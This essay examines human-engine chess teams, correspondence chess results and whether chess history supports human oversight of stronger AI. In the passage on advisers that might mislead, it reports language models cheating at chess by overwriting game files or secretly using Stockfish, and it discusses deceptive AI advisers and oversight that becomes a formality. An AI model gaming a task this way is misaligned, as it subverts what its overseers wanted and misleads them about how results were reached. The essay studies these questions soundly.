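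Zane organised only these two games. The second player faced a skilled deceiver, but he was also confused by chess notation and worried about the clock, and two games can't show which of these did the most harm. A faster design would ask many players to judge one position each. *AI debate*, a related post, gave readers a similar task, with written arguments from two imaginary AIs about the best move. With a few hundred players of different strengths, such a test could show how much stronger than the judge an adviser has to be before the judge does no better than guessing.

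## Teams of humans and engines, and the critics of the centaur story

An expert who sometimes catches an engine's mistake should play better with the engine than the engine plays alone. Players call a team of a human and one or more engines a centaur. The centaur story is the claim that such a team beats an engine alone, and its proponents offer it as a model for work with AI. Centaurs won tournaments for several years, but it is less clear what the humans added, and whatever advantage the teams had over engines alone has become very hard to find.

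### Kasparov's idea and two amateurs

In 1998, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, each with a computer beside the board. Both could consult an engine of their choice and a database of several million games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the engines had cancelled out his advantage in tactics, since neither player had to worry about blunders. He also felt they left more room for planning and creativity, though the players had little time to consult them.

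The website Playchess later opened the idea to everyone, hosting eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 that people, engines and any mixture of the two could enter. In June 2005, teams of grandmasters with computers knocked out most of the engines playing alone. According to Kasparov, even Hydra, which crushed Michael Adams that month, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

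But the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who played as ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398. They had three computers and four engines. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2½ to 1½. Many people suspected Kasparov of secretly helping them, which he denied.

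Kasparov concluded that the amateurs won through a better process. Their skill at getting their computers to analyze the right positions very deeply outweighed the grandmasters' understanding of chess and other entrants' faster hardware.

A four-game final is weak evidence that the amateurs won because of their process. If two equally strong teams draw half their games, about 73 per cent of four-game matches between them will have a winner. ZackS had also come through the qualifier, so luck in the final doesn't explain the whole run. But nobody tried giving the same computers to different operators, so crediting the process remains a guess.

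Cowen discussed these tournaments at length in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. He argued that a person with a computer was stronger than a computer alone, provided the person knew what they were doing, and that this had lessons for the labour market.

### What the human did

In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), Cowen listed four ways a person could improve on an engine. They could direct it to search some lines more deeply and drop others, and have several engines spend longer on moves they disagreed about. They could also manage the clock, for instance by cutting short a long search when a recapture was obvious, and set traps for an opponent's engine by studying its opening book, the stored moves it plays without calculating.

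Cowen was most impressed by how teams used disagreements between engines. Suppose a team runs three engines, and two recommend a rook move while the third recommends a pawn sacrifice. The team enters the sacrifice on all three computers and lets them search from there. After ten minutes, the two engines that recommended the rook move score the sacrifice higher, so the team plays it without anyone having to see for themselves that it was good.

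Even a modest ability to pick the right engine when two engines disagree can help a lot. Imagine two equally strong engines that each make a serious mistake in 4 positions out of 100, but never in the same ones, so they disagree in 8 positions. Someone who chooses between them by tossing a coin will make 4 mistakes on average, as many as either engine alone, while someone who picks the right engine three times out of four will average only 2.

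Human-engine teams worked best while engines had faults that a regular user could recognise. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), Cowen gives examples of what team members knew: Rybka had a slightly better opening book, Fritz was better in closed endgames, and Houdini was the best defender. He stresses that the person's job was to choose between programs or give one line more computing time, not to replace the machine's judgement of a position with their own.

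### Grading the teams' moves

The fullest data on the early tournaments come from Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). Regan compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, using Stockfish 4 to grade the moves. Because the two groups were almost equal in size, the teams should have taken about half of the top places if they played no better than the engines.

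They took 85 of the top 100 places for agreement with Stockfish's first choice. For average error, however, they got slightly less than half.

One possible reason for the difference is that teams compared several engines, and a move that several engines rate highly is also more likely to be Stockfish's top choice. As with the grading of human players, this raises the share of matching moves much more than it lowers the average error. The 85 places therefore probably overstate how much better the teams played.

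Comparing average errors may be unfair to the teams, though, because they had less time. The lowest average errors among the engine results came from CEGT, a series of engine matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves. The teams had 60 to 90 minutes for a whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

Regan used Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves in an earlier version of the study. Many teams had used older versions of Rybka, so the evaluations might have been biased towards their moves. That kind of bias is much less likely with Stockfish 4, which came out in August 2013, five years after the last of the tournaments.

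The tournament standings favour the teams more clearly. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) note in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently took first place, although engines were already stronger than any human. Some teams also ran several computers at once, so isolating what the people added would have required entering the same computers with a simple automatic rule for choosing between their moves.

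### Chess strength and skill with engines

If centaurs did well because of their human members, it matters whether chess skill was what helped. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (2023), Krakowski, Luger and Raisch followed 112 players through three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. The players were unaided in ordinary games and could consult an engine at any time in centaur games. In engine games, the program chose every move, and the person only selected and tuned the program.

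In ordinary games, a rating one standard deviation higher (183 points) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, a higher rating had no detectable effect on winning, but it lowered the chance of losing by 0.01 percentage points, apparently per rating point. Krakowski and colleagues call this effect negligible, but it would amount to about 2 percentage points for the same 183-point difference. Chess strength may therefore have helped a little in centaur games, though far less than in ordinary ones.

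Skill at working with engines mattered more. Krakowski and colleagues estimated this skill from a player's earlier results in centaur tournaments. An increase of one standard deviation raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. They found no link between this skill and a player's chess rating. They looked into the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computing or data science and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average rating was 1994.

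A good record in centaur tournaments could also come from owning a faster computer, and Krakowski and colleagues don't list computer speed among their controls. They did control for the engine's rating and the number of games played. They also tried a measure that doesn't depend on past results, the number of different engines a player had used, and found that players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. This makes it more plausible that good records reflect real skill, although players who use many engines may well buy faster computers too.

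The players in the study had an average rating of just over 1800, while their engines averaged 3155. A player rated 1900 may add no more to such an engine's play than one rated 1700, because neither sees anything the engine has missed. This leaves open whether a grandmaster rated 2700 would have added more.

Krakowski and colleagues have a partial answer. The first centaur tournaments attracted much stronger players, with an average rating of 2462 in 2005, and Krakowski and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the analysis on games from 2005 to 2008. They think strong players left later because their chess skill no longer gave them an advantage. But 2462 is more than three standard deviations above the average for the whole sample, so players of that strength can't make up much of the data, and the repeated analysis probably rests on few games. Even the 2005 players were, on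 average, well below the world elite.

### From partner to liability

Cowen foresaw that people would stop improving on the engines' play. In his 2013 post, he reported that members of a computer chess forum thought people no longer added anything in ninety-minute games, though they still did at a day per move. As engines improved, users had to look deeper to find serious disagreements between them and had more trouble sensing which one to trust. In the example of the two engines, someone who can no longer tell which is right does no better than choosing at random. If they also sometimes enter the wrong move, the engine would do better without them.

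Cowen also applied the lesson to work. Someone might train to help a computer read medical scans and add value for thirteen years, but each year it takes them longer to improve on the computer's reading, until they can't improve on it at all.

The writer Gwern was much harsher in a comment that a LessWrong user reposted as *Gwern about centaurs*. Gwern argued that the centaur era had lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. Gwern thought engines were obviously going to keep improving, so it was irresponsible to present a passing phase as a reason not to worry about unemployment.

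The length of that phase is hard to check. It lasted eight years if it began in 2005, when open tournaments started, and ended in 2013, when the forum members had doubts. If it began with León, it lasted fifteen. The big freestyle tournaments stopped in 2008, so the 2013 end date rests mostly on the opinions of heavy engine users.

One reader objected that lessons from games with fixed rules and no hidden information don't generalise so easily to all human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have generalised from chess either, back when they liked the conclusion. The blog New Savanna (2022) similarly complained that Cowen over-generalised from freestyle chess to tasks without such clear boundaries. Its example was language, which it said six-year-olds still understood better than computers. Language models have since made that example look dated. The general objection still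 has some force, but it applies to pessimistic lessons from chess as much as to optimistic ones.

By 2018 Cowen was calling cooperation between people and machines in chess "a loser right now", but he thought it might return. He expected that once there were several programs like AlphaZero, they would sometimes disagree, and a person might again be useful in deciding between them. He wrote as if AlphaZero were the only such program, although Leela was already available.

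Programs also took over the job of comparing engines. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) points to Zahavy and colleagues, who had tested engines on fortresses. They combined up to ten decision-making systems, built from AlphaZero and each trained for a different strategy. When one approach got stuck, the program switched to another. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone, so comparing different engines was still worthwhile when a program did it.

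### Five days a move

People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess. Players in the official world championship send their moves over the internet and have 50 days for every ten moves. The rules allow engines, databases and tablebases, so nearly every serious competitor is a centaur.

Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd championship in 2022, describes how a person used to beat other people's engines in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In one game he reached a position from a 2014 opening book, which recommended castling. Engines of the time also rated castling highly, because it led to an endgame with White a pawn ahead. But Black could hold that endgame by blockading the dark squares. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different, winning endgame, though the win was too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

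He tried something similar against stronger engines in the championship final. His game against Sergey Osipov had a locked pawn structure, and he planned to provoke Black into advancing first the a-pawn and then the b-pawn, one square at a time, as far as b3. He could then have doubled his rooks on the g-file and broken through. It took him 37 moves to lure the b-pawn to b5. He believed he could force the next step too, but not before the fifty-move rule made the game a draw, so he tried another route. The game was drawn after 119 moves.

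Wins have become rare in the world finals. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the first 32, and the international federation's report covers the 33rd.

| World final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 37% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 69% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
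| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

Even these figures overstate how often one player outplays another. The 32nd final had 17 decisive games, but the player who finished last lost 13 of them. A poster in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of those games through Stockfish and found the final positions were level, so the player had probably lost for reasons other than chess. Edwards won the title with two wins, and says one of them came from an opponent's clerical error.

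The federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who received those wins shared the title. The other six had drawn with him, presumably before he died, and so did not share it.

The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54 per cent of its games had finished, all of them draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

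### Useless humans or a drawn game

These draws suggest that the human members of the teams no longer make a difference. But if chess is a draw with good play, and both sides now play well enough to draw, the games would be drawn however much the humans added.

The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes Steinitz, the first world champion, who wrote that all experts agreed that a game should end in a draw if both sides play properly. Yet three-quarters of the games in his 1886 title match were decisive, compared with fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. The Spectator attributes the difference to modern players making far fewer mistakes.

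Contests between engines have the same problem. According to users in a Lichess forum thread called *ELO rating*, the organisers of a leading engine championship make the programs start from openings chosen to give White an advantage of about a pawn. They say that even with an advantage of 0.80, almost every game would be a draw. So from the normal starting position, the stronger engine would hardly ever win either. The posters are anonymous, but their account agrees with the results of the correspondence finals.

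The draws are therefore poor evidence that people add nothing, because the normal starting position gives them almost no chance to make a difference. But the draws aren't evidence that people do add something, either. When a game is decisive, a human mistake is often the cause. One user in the thread cited a recent loss in a qualifying tournament as proof that engines could still improve. Another pointed out that the loser had made a move that worsened his position by the equivalent of about six pawns, which even a weak engine detected at once. Whether the player overrode the engine or entered the wrong move, he would have done better to let the engine play.

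Another user suggested entering correspondence tournaments and playing whatever move Stockfish chose after three minutes, and expected every game to be a draw. That outcome would show that a player can get the usual result with almost no effort, but a small human contribution could still go undetected.

A better experiment would start from the unbalanced openings that engine championships use. Teams would play each opening twice, once with each colour, against the same engine running alone on the same hardware. If the people add nothing, the teams should score about 50 per cent. Over several thousand games, a score of 53 per cent would be good evidence that the people still contribute, and 47 per cent would be good evidence that they do harm.

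### A team without a person in it

Defenders of centaurs can also argue that humans and engines still have different strengths, and that the hard part is knowing when to listen to which. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested this with simulated teams. Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to choose the moves people would, played the human's part at a strength of about 1900. Its partner was Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. Neither looked ahead, so both were far weaker than a normal engine. The team played any move they agreed on, and a "manager" decided between them when they disagreed.

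Each team played 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with a stronger Stockfish as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team, with a network trained to manage | 0.54 |
| Team, with an "oracle" as manager | 0.80 |

The Stockfish manager was surprisingly poor at choosing moves for the team. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but it raised the team's score only to about 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein think its strength was the problem, because it evaluated each suggestion as if it would play the rest of the game itself, and so accepted sharp moves that Maia and Leela couldn't follow up properly.

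The trained network did better, though it saw only the position and not the two suggestions. It had learned from the results of many games which partner to follow in a given position. When Shoresh and Loewenstein examined the network, they found that it paid more attention to pieces under attack than to other pieces, so it had learned some chess. They conclude that a manager needs some knowledge of the game, but needn't know more than the players it manages. That fits the success of ZackS, who were club players rather than complete beginners.

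The team did less well when Leela was much stronger than Maia. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried three increasingly strong versions of Leela. Both Stockfish and the trained network still improved on Leela alone with the weakest version, but neither did with the two stronger ones.

A simple calculation shows why an uneven team is so hard to manage. Suppose the stronger partner errs in a share *a* of positions and the weaker one in a share *b*, never in the same positions. They disagree in a share *a* + *b*, and always following the stronger partner leads to errors in a share *a*. To do better than that, the manager has to pick the right partner in more than

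b / (a + b)

of the disagreements. If both err in 4 positions out of 100, anything above half is enough. If the stronger one errs in 1 and the weaker one in 20, the manager has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. Today's engines are so far ahead of people that the figure for a real centaur would be higher still.

The oracle improved on Leela even in the most uneven teams, and Shoresh and Loewenstein see this as a sign that the human-like partner could still contribute a lot. But the oracle got to try both suggestions against a copy of the actual opponent and choose the one that worked better. A second suggestion could help the oracle even if it came from a poor player, because it adds another chance to find a move that works against that opponent. To show that the help came from Maia's human style, someone would have to pair Leela with an equally weak partner that doesn't play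 like a person. The experiment also involved no real people, and real players have no oracle.

### Contributing and understanding

A team's results can show whether a person improved on the engine, but not how much chess that person understands. Someone can understand exactly how to give mate with a king and rook and still add nothing to a tablebase, which already plays the ending perfectly. ZackS, by contrast, may have added a great deal to their engines while understanding far less about chess than the grandmasters they beat.

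Hartmann (2008), in *Garry Kasparov Is a Cyborg, or What ChessBase Teaches Us about Technology*, describes two kinds of engine user who differ in this way. In 2002 the American master Tim Mirabile was preparing to play the grandmaster Igor Novikov. For a position in one of Novikov's 1987 games, the engine Fritz suggested a rook move that put pressure on a weak pawn. Mirabile knew that engines misjudged some positions, so he adopted the move only after trying variations of his own and checking Fritz's evaluation against his. Novikov played into the prepared line, and Mirabile won in 44 moves.

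The other users ran copies of a free engine called Crafty on chess servers and let it play all their games. They boasted when their copy beat a grandmaster. Like Mirabile, they hadn't found the winning ideas themselves, but they also didn't need to understand any of the moves. Mirabile had tested the rook move until he was satisfied that it worked, and then had to win the game from there on his own.

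Edwards could explain his plan against Osipov step by step, including the purpose of each pawn move. The game ended in a draw, as it probably would have if he had copied every move from an engine, so the result is almost no evidence of how well he understood the position.

Players who can no longer contribute may still come to understand less over time, because they have lost a reason to study. When Edwards could win by out-researching his opponents, many hours on one position might earn him a point. A player who can now draw every game by copying an engine gains little from the same work. But correspondence players haven't given up. Tani reports that entries for the preliminary round of the world championship rose by almost 23 per cent in 2026.

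## Whether the chess record supports human oversight of stronger AI

Optimists and pessimists about human oversight of AI both cite chess, and they agree on most of the history. Optimists stress that players kept learning after engines overtook them, while pessimists stress that players eventually had nothing left to add to an engine's play.

### Two arguments from the same history

The journalist Francisco Toro argued in Persuasion in 2023 that AI had "turbocharged" human mastery of chess instead of displacing it as people had feared. He expected lawyers, doctors and engineers to become much better at their jobs by preparing with AI, as grandmasters do with engines.

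Toro was writing about skill at work. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, come closer to oversight. They build on the experiment in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts, and imagine a language model that talks with a player, works out what the player doesn't yet grasp, and designs puzzles to teach it. They hope that conversations like this will help people keep up with AI systems in general. Extended to oversight, the argument has five steps:

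1. Engines far surpassed people at chess.
2. Experts nevertheless kept or increased their understanding of the game.
3. That understanding lets them judge what engines do.
4. The conditions that made this possible in chess also hold for AI elsewhere.
5. So people who oversee AI systems can keep enough understanding to oversee them.

Nobody disputes that engines surpassed people, and players adopted new ideas from them, even if the engines' play now contains far more that players don't understand. Using the chess record to support human oversight of stronger AI also requires two doubtful assumptions, that players can judge engines and that other fields resemble chess.

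The pessimistic argument starts from the decline of centaurs, teams of a human and a chess engine. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that a human contribution that helped when chess programs were imperfect "may become neutral or harmful" as they improve, and expects the same in science. He cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone. When the AI was the stronger partner, adding a person often made the results worse. King warns against keeping a human "ceremonially" in the loop.

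Gwern, the critic of the centaur story, uses "ultrahuman" for the stage at which nobody can improve a machine's results even with the best tools. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the passage and judges that chess had reached this stage by 2020. The pessimists conclude that if people can't improve a system's decisions, their approval is a formality. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes such oversight as "a signature". A reader of Toro's essay said his own doctor had similarly predicted that "the doctor will specialize in taking responsibility".

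In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight altogether. He says people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore an AI's advice most often when it would help them most. He thinks they should commit in advance to deferring to the AI, as Odysseus bound himself to the mast. This is sensible advice if the AI is known to be better and to have the same goal as the person. A large part of the purpose of oversight is to check those two conditions, and deferring is dangerous while either is in doubt.

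### What an overseer has to be able to do

Human oversight of stronger AI can't require people to match the system's ability. The hopeful argument from chess starts from the fact that nobody has been able to match the best engines for about twenty years. If overseers had to match the system, that fact would refute the argument's conclusion.

A more realistic demand is that overseers can follow the system's reasons. Michie, who described the human window, proposed a test for this, which King recommends for AI in science. A program passes if people who are taught what it has learned perform better than they could by studying the same data alone. In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues reported that a program had passed. Their participants couldn't reliably work out a relation from examples, but they could apply it to new cases once they saw the definition the program had learned.

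The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts improved too, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the concepts would pass Michie's test. Even if they did, that would show only that people had learned something useful, not that they knew why the system made a particular decision.

The least demanding standard for oversight is catching serious errors, and chess offers some evidence that humans can meet it, since players can recognise fortresses that engines misjudge. Whether the decline of centaurs counts against this depends on how much harm a mistaken objection does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, one of which would do damage equivalent to losing 10,000 hours of work. A reviewer has a 50% chance of catching it, but also stops 20 sound decisions, wasting 10 hours each time. On average the reviewer saves 5,000 hours and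 wastes 200, even though about 40 out of 41 objections are wrong.

In a chess game, the same reviewer would do serious damage, because every mistaken objection would replace a good move with a worse one. A person who can't improve an engine's play could therefore still be a useful safeguard in settings where a false alarm only causes a delay.

Such a reviewer would be hard to keep alert, because someone who is nearly always wrong to object will be tempted to stop objecting. The World Economic Forum cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to catch problems the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. They erred around 55 per cent of the time, even when the information needed to catch the mistake was in front of them.

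For oversight to work, the errors that people can see also have to be the ones that matter. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* concludes from fortresses that an AI system might fail at tasks people find easy and still defeat them in a struggle for control of the future. Stockfish's blind spot for fortresses has never helped a champion beat it in a match, and an overseer who knew only of a similarly harmless flaw in an AI system would be little better off.

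The effect of a gap in ability seems to depend heavily on the overseer's task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often a weaker party would successfully oversee a stronger one in several games. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, on a scale modelled on Elo ratings, the estimated success rate ranges from 9.4 per cent in a game called Wargames to 51.7 per cent in a debate. The simulations covered only a single step of oversight, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the large difference between tasks suggests that choosing a good procedure could matter about as much as having an expert overseer.

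### How far other fields resemble chess

According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), few fields combine formal structure, mature human expertise, superhuman machines and verifiable decisions as fully as chess does. This makes chess convenient for research, but it is also a reason to doubt that its lessons apply to other fields. The table gives a rough judgement of how far three other fields share the conditions under which chess players learned from engines.

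| Condition in chess | AI research | Medicine | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No, new models keep changing the subject | Partly, biology is stable but treatments change | Partly, languages are stable but requirements change |
| A clear final result | For test scores, not for safety | Often late or uncertain | For tests, less so for security |
| Free and unlimited replay | For small experiments | No | Mostly, before release |
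| Machines with no interest in misleading users | Not assured | Yes for simple detectors, not assured for language models | Not assured |
| Human-only competition | No | No | Very little |
| Decades to adapt | No | Perhaps, where adoption is slow | No |

A chess player who doubts an engine's evaluation can repeatedly try other moves against it, because the rules are fixed, the results are clear and any position can be replayed. A doctor choosing between two drugs can't give a patient one for a year, then return to the same starting point and try the other. Clinical trials compare groups of patients instead, which takes years and shows the average effect rather than the best choice for a particular patient.

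Software comes closest to chess because a programmer can run a program that an AI wrote, change one line and run it again with little effort. But tests cover only the problems that somebody thought of, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years.

AI researchers can repeat small experiments too, but they can rarely afford to repeat the largest training runs, and they can't undo the effects of releasing a system. Their findings about one model also may not hold for its successor, whereas a chess player who learned in 1990 how to attack a weak pawn can still use that knowledge.

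### Advisers that might mislead

Stockfish is sometimes wrong, but nothing in how its developers build it rewards fooling the person who reads its evaluation. A program that marks suspicious growths on a doctor's screen is much the same. Whether this condition holds therefore depends less on the field than on the kind of AI people use in it.

Language models that act on their own can behave differently from chess engines, even at chess. Fortune (2025) describes a Palisade Research experiment in which language models played chess through a computer's command line. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, both long since superseded, readily cheated. Models that cheated used Stockfish to find their moves or overwrote the game's files. This shows a model getting a result by means that nobody wanted, which a chess engine cannot do, though it isn't quite the same as deceiving a user.

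Kim and colleagues accept that their method relies on a cooperative model and may be unsuitable for a deceptive one. They wrote in 2025 that the most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to catch up while that was true. King points out that nature doesn't try to deceive scientists, which is an advantage wherever an experiment can test what an AI proposes.

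*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* observes that a dishonest adviser can say anything an honest one can. It also describes a case in which people should follow an adviser they distrust. A prize is behind one of ten doors, and an adviser knows which one. There is only a 20 per cent chance that the adviser is honest, and a dishonest adviser always names a wrong door. Following the advice wins the prize 20 per cent of the time, while guessing wins it 10 per cent of the time. A person who cannot check the advice may therefore do best to follow an adviser who is probably dishonest, but doing so is not oversight.

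### Practice without the machine

Chess players still train their own minds because tournaments forbid engines. The psychologist Stafford argues in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that chess boomed after Deep Blue because people like playing it and want to see the best human win. That is a good reason to expect human chess to survive, but it applies much less to medicine, because patients want the right diagnosis and few of them care whether the radiologist reached it unaided.

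Even in chess, players get less practice at analysis when no rule keeps engines out. In Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, a reply to Toro, Sam Kahn recalls that players used to argue over a finished game while onlookers suggested moves. After a game at a recent tournament, his opponent typed the moves into a chess program, which found many blunders in what had seemed a hard-fought draw. The program was presumably right, but neither player had to work out why.

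The World Economic Forum argues that the same thing happens at work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of drafting them may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out.

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill in this way comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without AI.

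Other doctors dispute that this was a loss of skill, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises their objections. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly.

A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards, and none of these differences was significant. The seven less experienced doctors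 found more polyps with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they had no measurable gain once it was removed.

The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. The AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they had little reason to rely on it, and they averaged only about 180 procedures each with it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase. Users might rely much more on a tool that outperformed them, as a chess engine does.

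The evidence on people who are still learning is also mixed, though more of it is worrying. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help understood concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, which are skills people need to check what an AI has written. Anthropic, quoted in *Vibe Coding* (2026), acknowledges that productivity gains may "come at the cost of skills necessary to validate AI-written code".

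By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, although the study covered only six doctors. How learners use the help probably matters more than whether they have it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse after losing access to it. Their later skill depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked. Chess club members who had a button that revealed the best move learned less, apparently for the same reason.

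Employers could make workers practise without AI, as tournaments make chess players play without engines. Pilots have to fly regularly without the autopilot, and the World Economic Forum wants similar compulsory practice for workers who oversee AI. This would be expensive, because unaided work such as contract drafting is slower and, unlike a chess tournament, doesn't attract an audience or sponsors.

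### Less time to adapt

Engines took most of a decade to overtake the best players, and for years afterwards programmers still wrote the engines' evaluation functions by hand, using concepts that players knew. The chess world also adapted partly because younger players replaced older ones. By Toro's count in Persuasion, nine of the top ten players in 2023 were young enough to have learned the game mainly after Deep Blue's victory.

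Experts in other fields may have less than a generation to adapt. The World Economic Forum gives the example of GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65 per cent. The highest score by an AI model rose from 39 per cent in late 2023 to about 94 per cent by 2026, in less time than it takes to train a specialist doctor.

Test scores can improve well before workplaces change, and hospitals in particular tend to adopt new tools slowly. Learners today also have an advantage over chess players, because a language model can answer questions and follow-ups, whereas engines never explained anything. If its explanations become reliable enough, people might learn in years what took chess players decades. But language models still make too many mistakes when explaining chess moves for anyone to count on that.

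### A proof that came before understanding

Mathematicians recently accepted an answer from a machine without understanding the argument and without having to trust the machine. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper, only code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code ran to 17 million lines. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

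The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had to establish. Experts had checked that the library's formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly the library's statement. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, so a bug in one couldn't have let a false proof through.

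In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

Rubinstein's attempt to explain the proof shows how far understanding lagged behind it. By 22 November he had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. A shorter version of the proof, which may be easier to study, followed on 25 November. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

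At about the same time, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis became public. It was written by hand and meant for people to read, but within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. Mathematicians could rely on Alpöge's argument long before they could read it, but not on Masullo's, which they could read.

The Lean checks resemble a chess tablebase, which also gives a verdict that is certain but unexplained. With these checks, mathematicians don't need to rely on an AI system's honesty. A system that tried to deceive them would still have to produce a proof that passed the same checkers, and a valid proof is sound even if it comes from a dishonest system. The people involved needed to understand the theorem's short statement and have good reason to trust the checkers, but they didn't need to follow the 17 million lines of proof.

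### Why most decisions have no certificate

This approach works only where someone can define success precisely enough for a program to test for it. Even for a simple task, the definition can leave out something important. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that it works, and states the requirement as "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and the proof would be valid. The programmer also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. People who understand the subject still have to check that a formal statement is the right one, as the experts did for the Riemann hypothesis.

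Stating exactly what a sorting program should do takes two lines, but an exact statement of "this hospital's software keeps patients' records safe" would have to cover every way a record could leak, including some that nobody has thought of yet. Software can therefore follow mathematics only for properties that programmers can state exactly.

Doctors cannot prove by logic alone that a treatment is the best one for a patient, because that depends on facts about the patient's body that nobody fully knows and on what the patient cares about. More evidence can make the claim more likely but not certain. AI researchers face a similar problem with the claim that matters most to them, that a system will not do serious harm, because nobody has stated it formally in a way a checker could test.

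Chess shows that an exact definition of success isn't always enough to prove which move is better. The rules define checkmate, and tablebases can prove the result of any ending with seven pieces. Proving the result from a full board would require accounting for more continuations than any computer could store. An engine's preference for one opening move over another is therefore still an estimate, even though the question has a definite answer.

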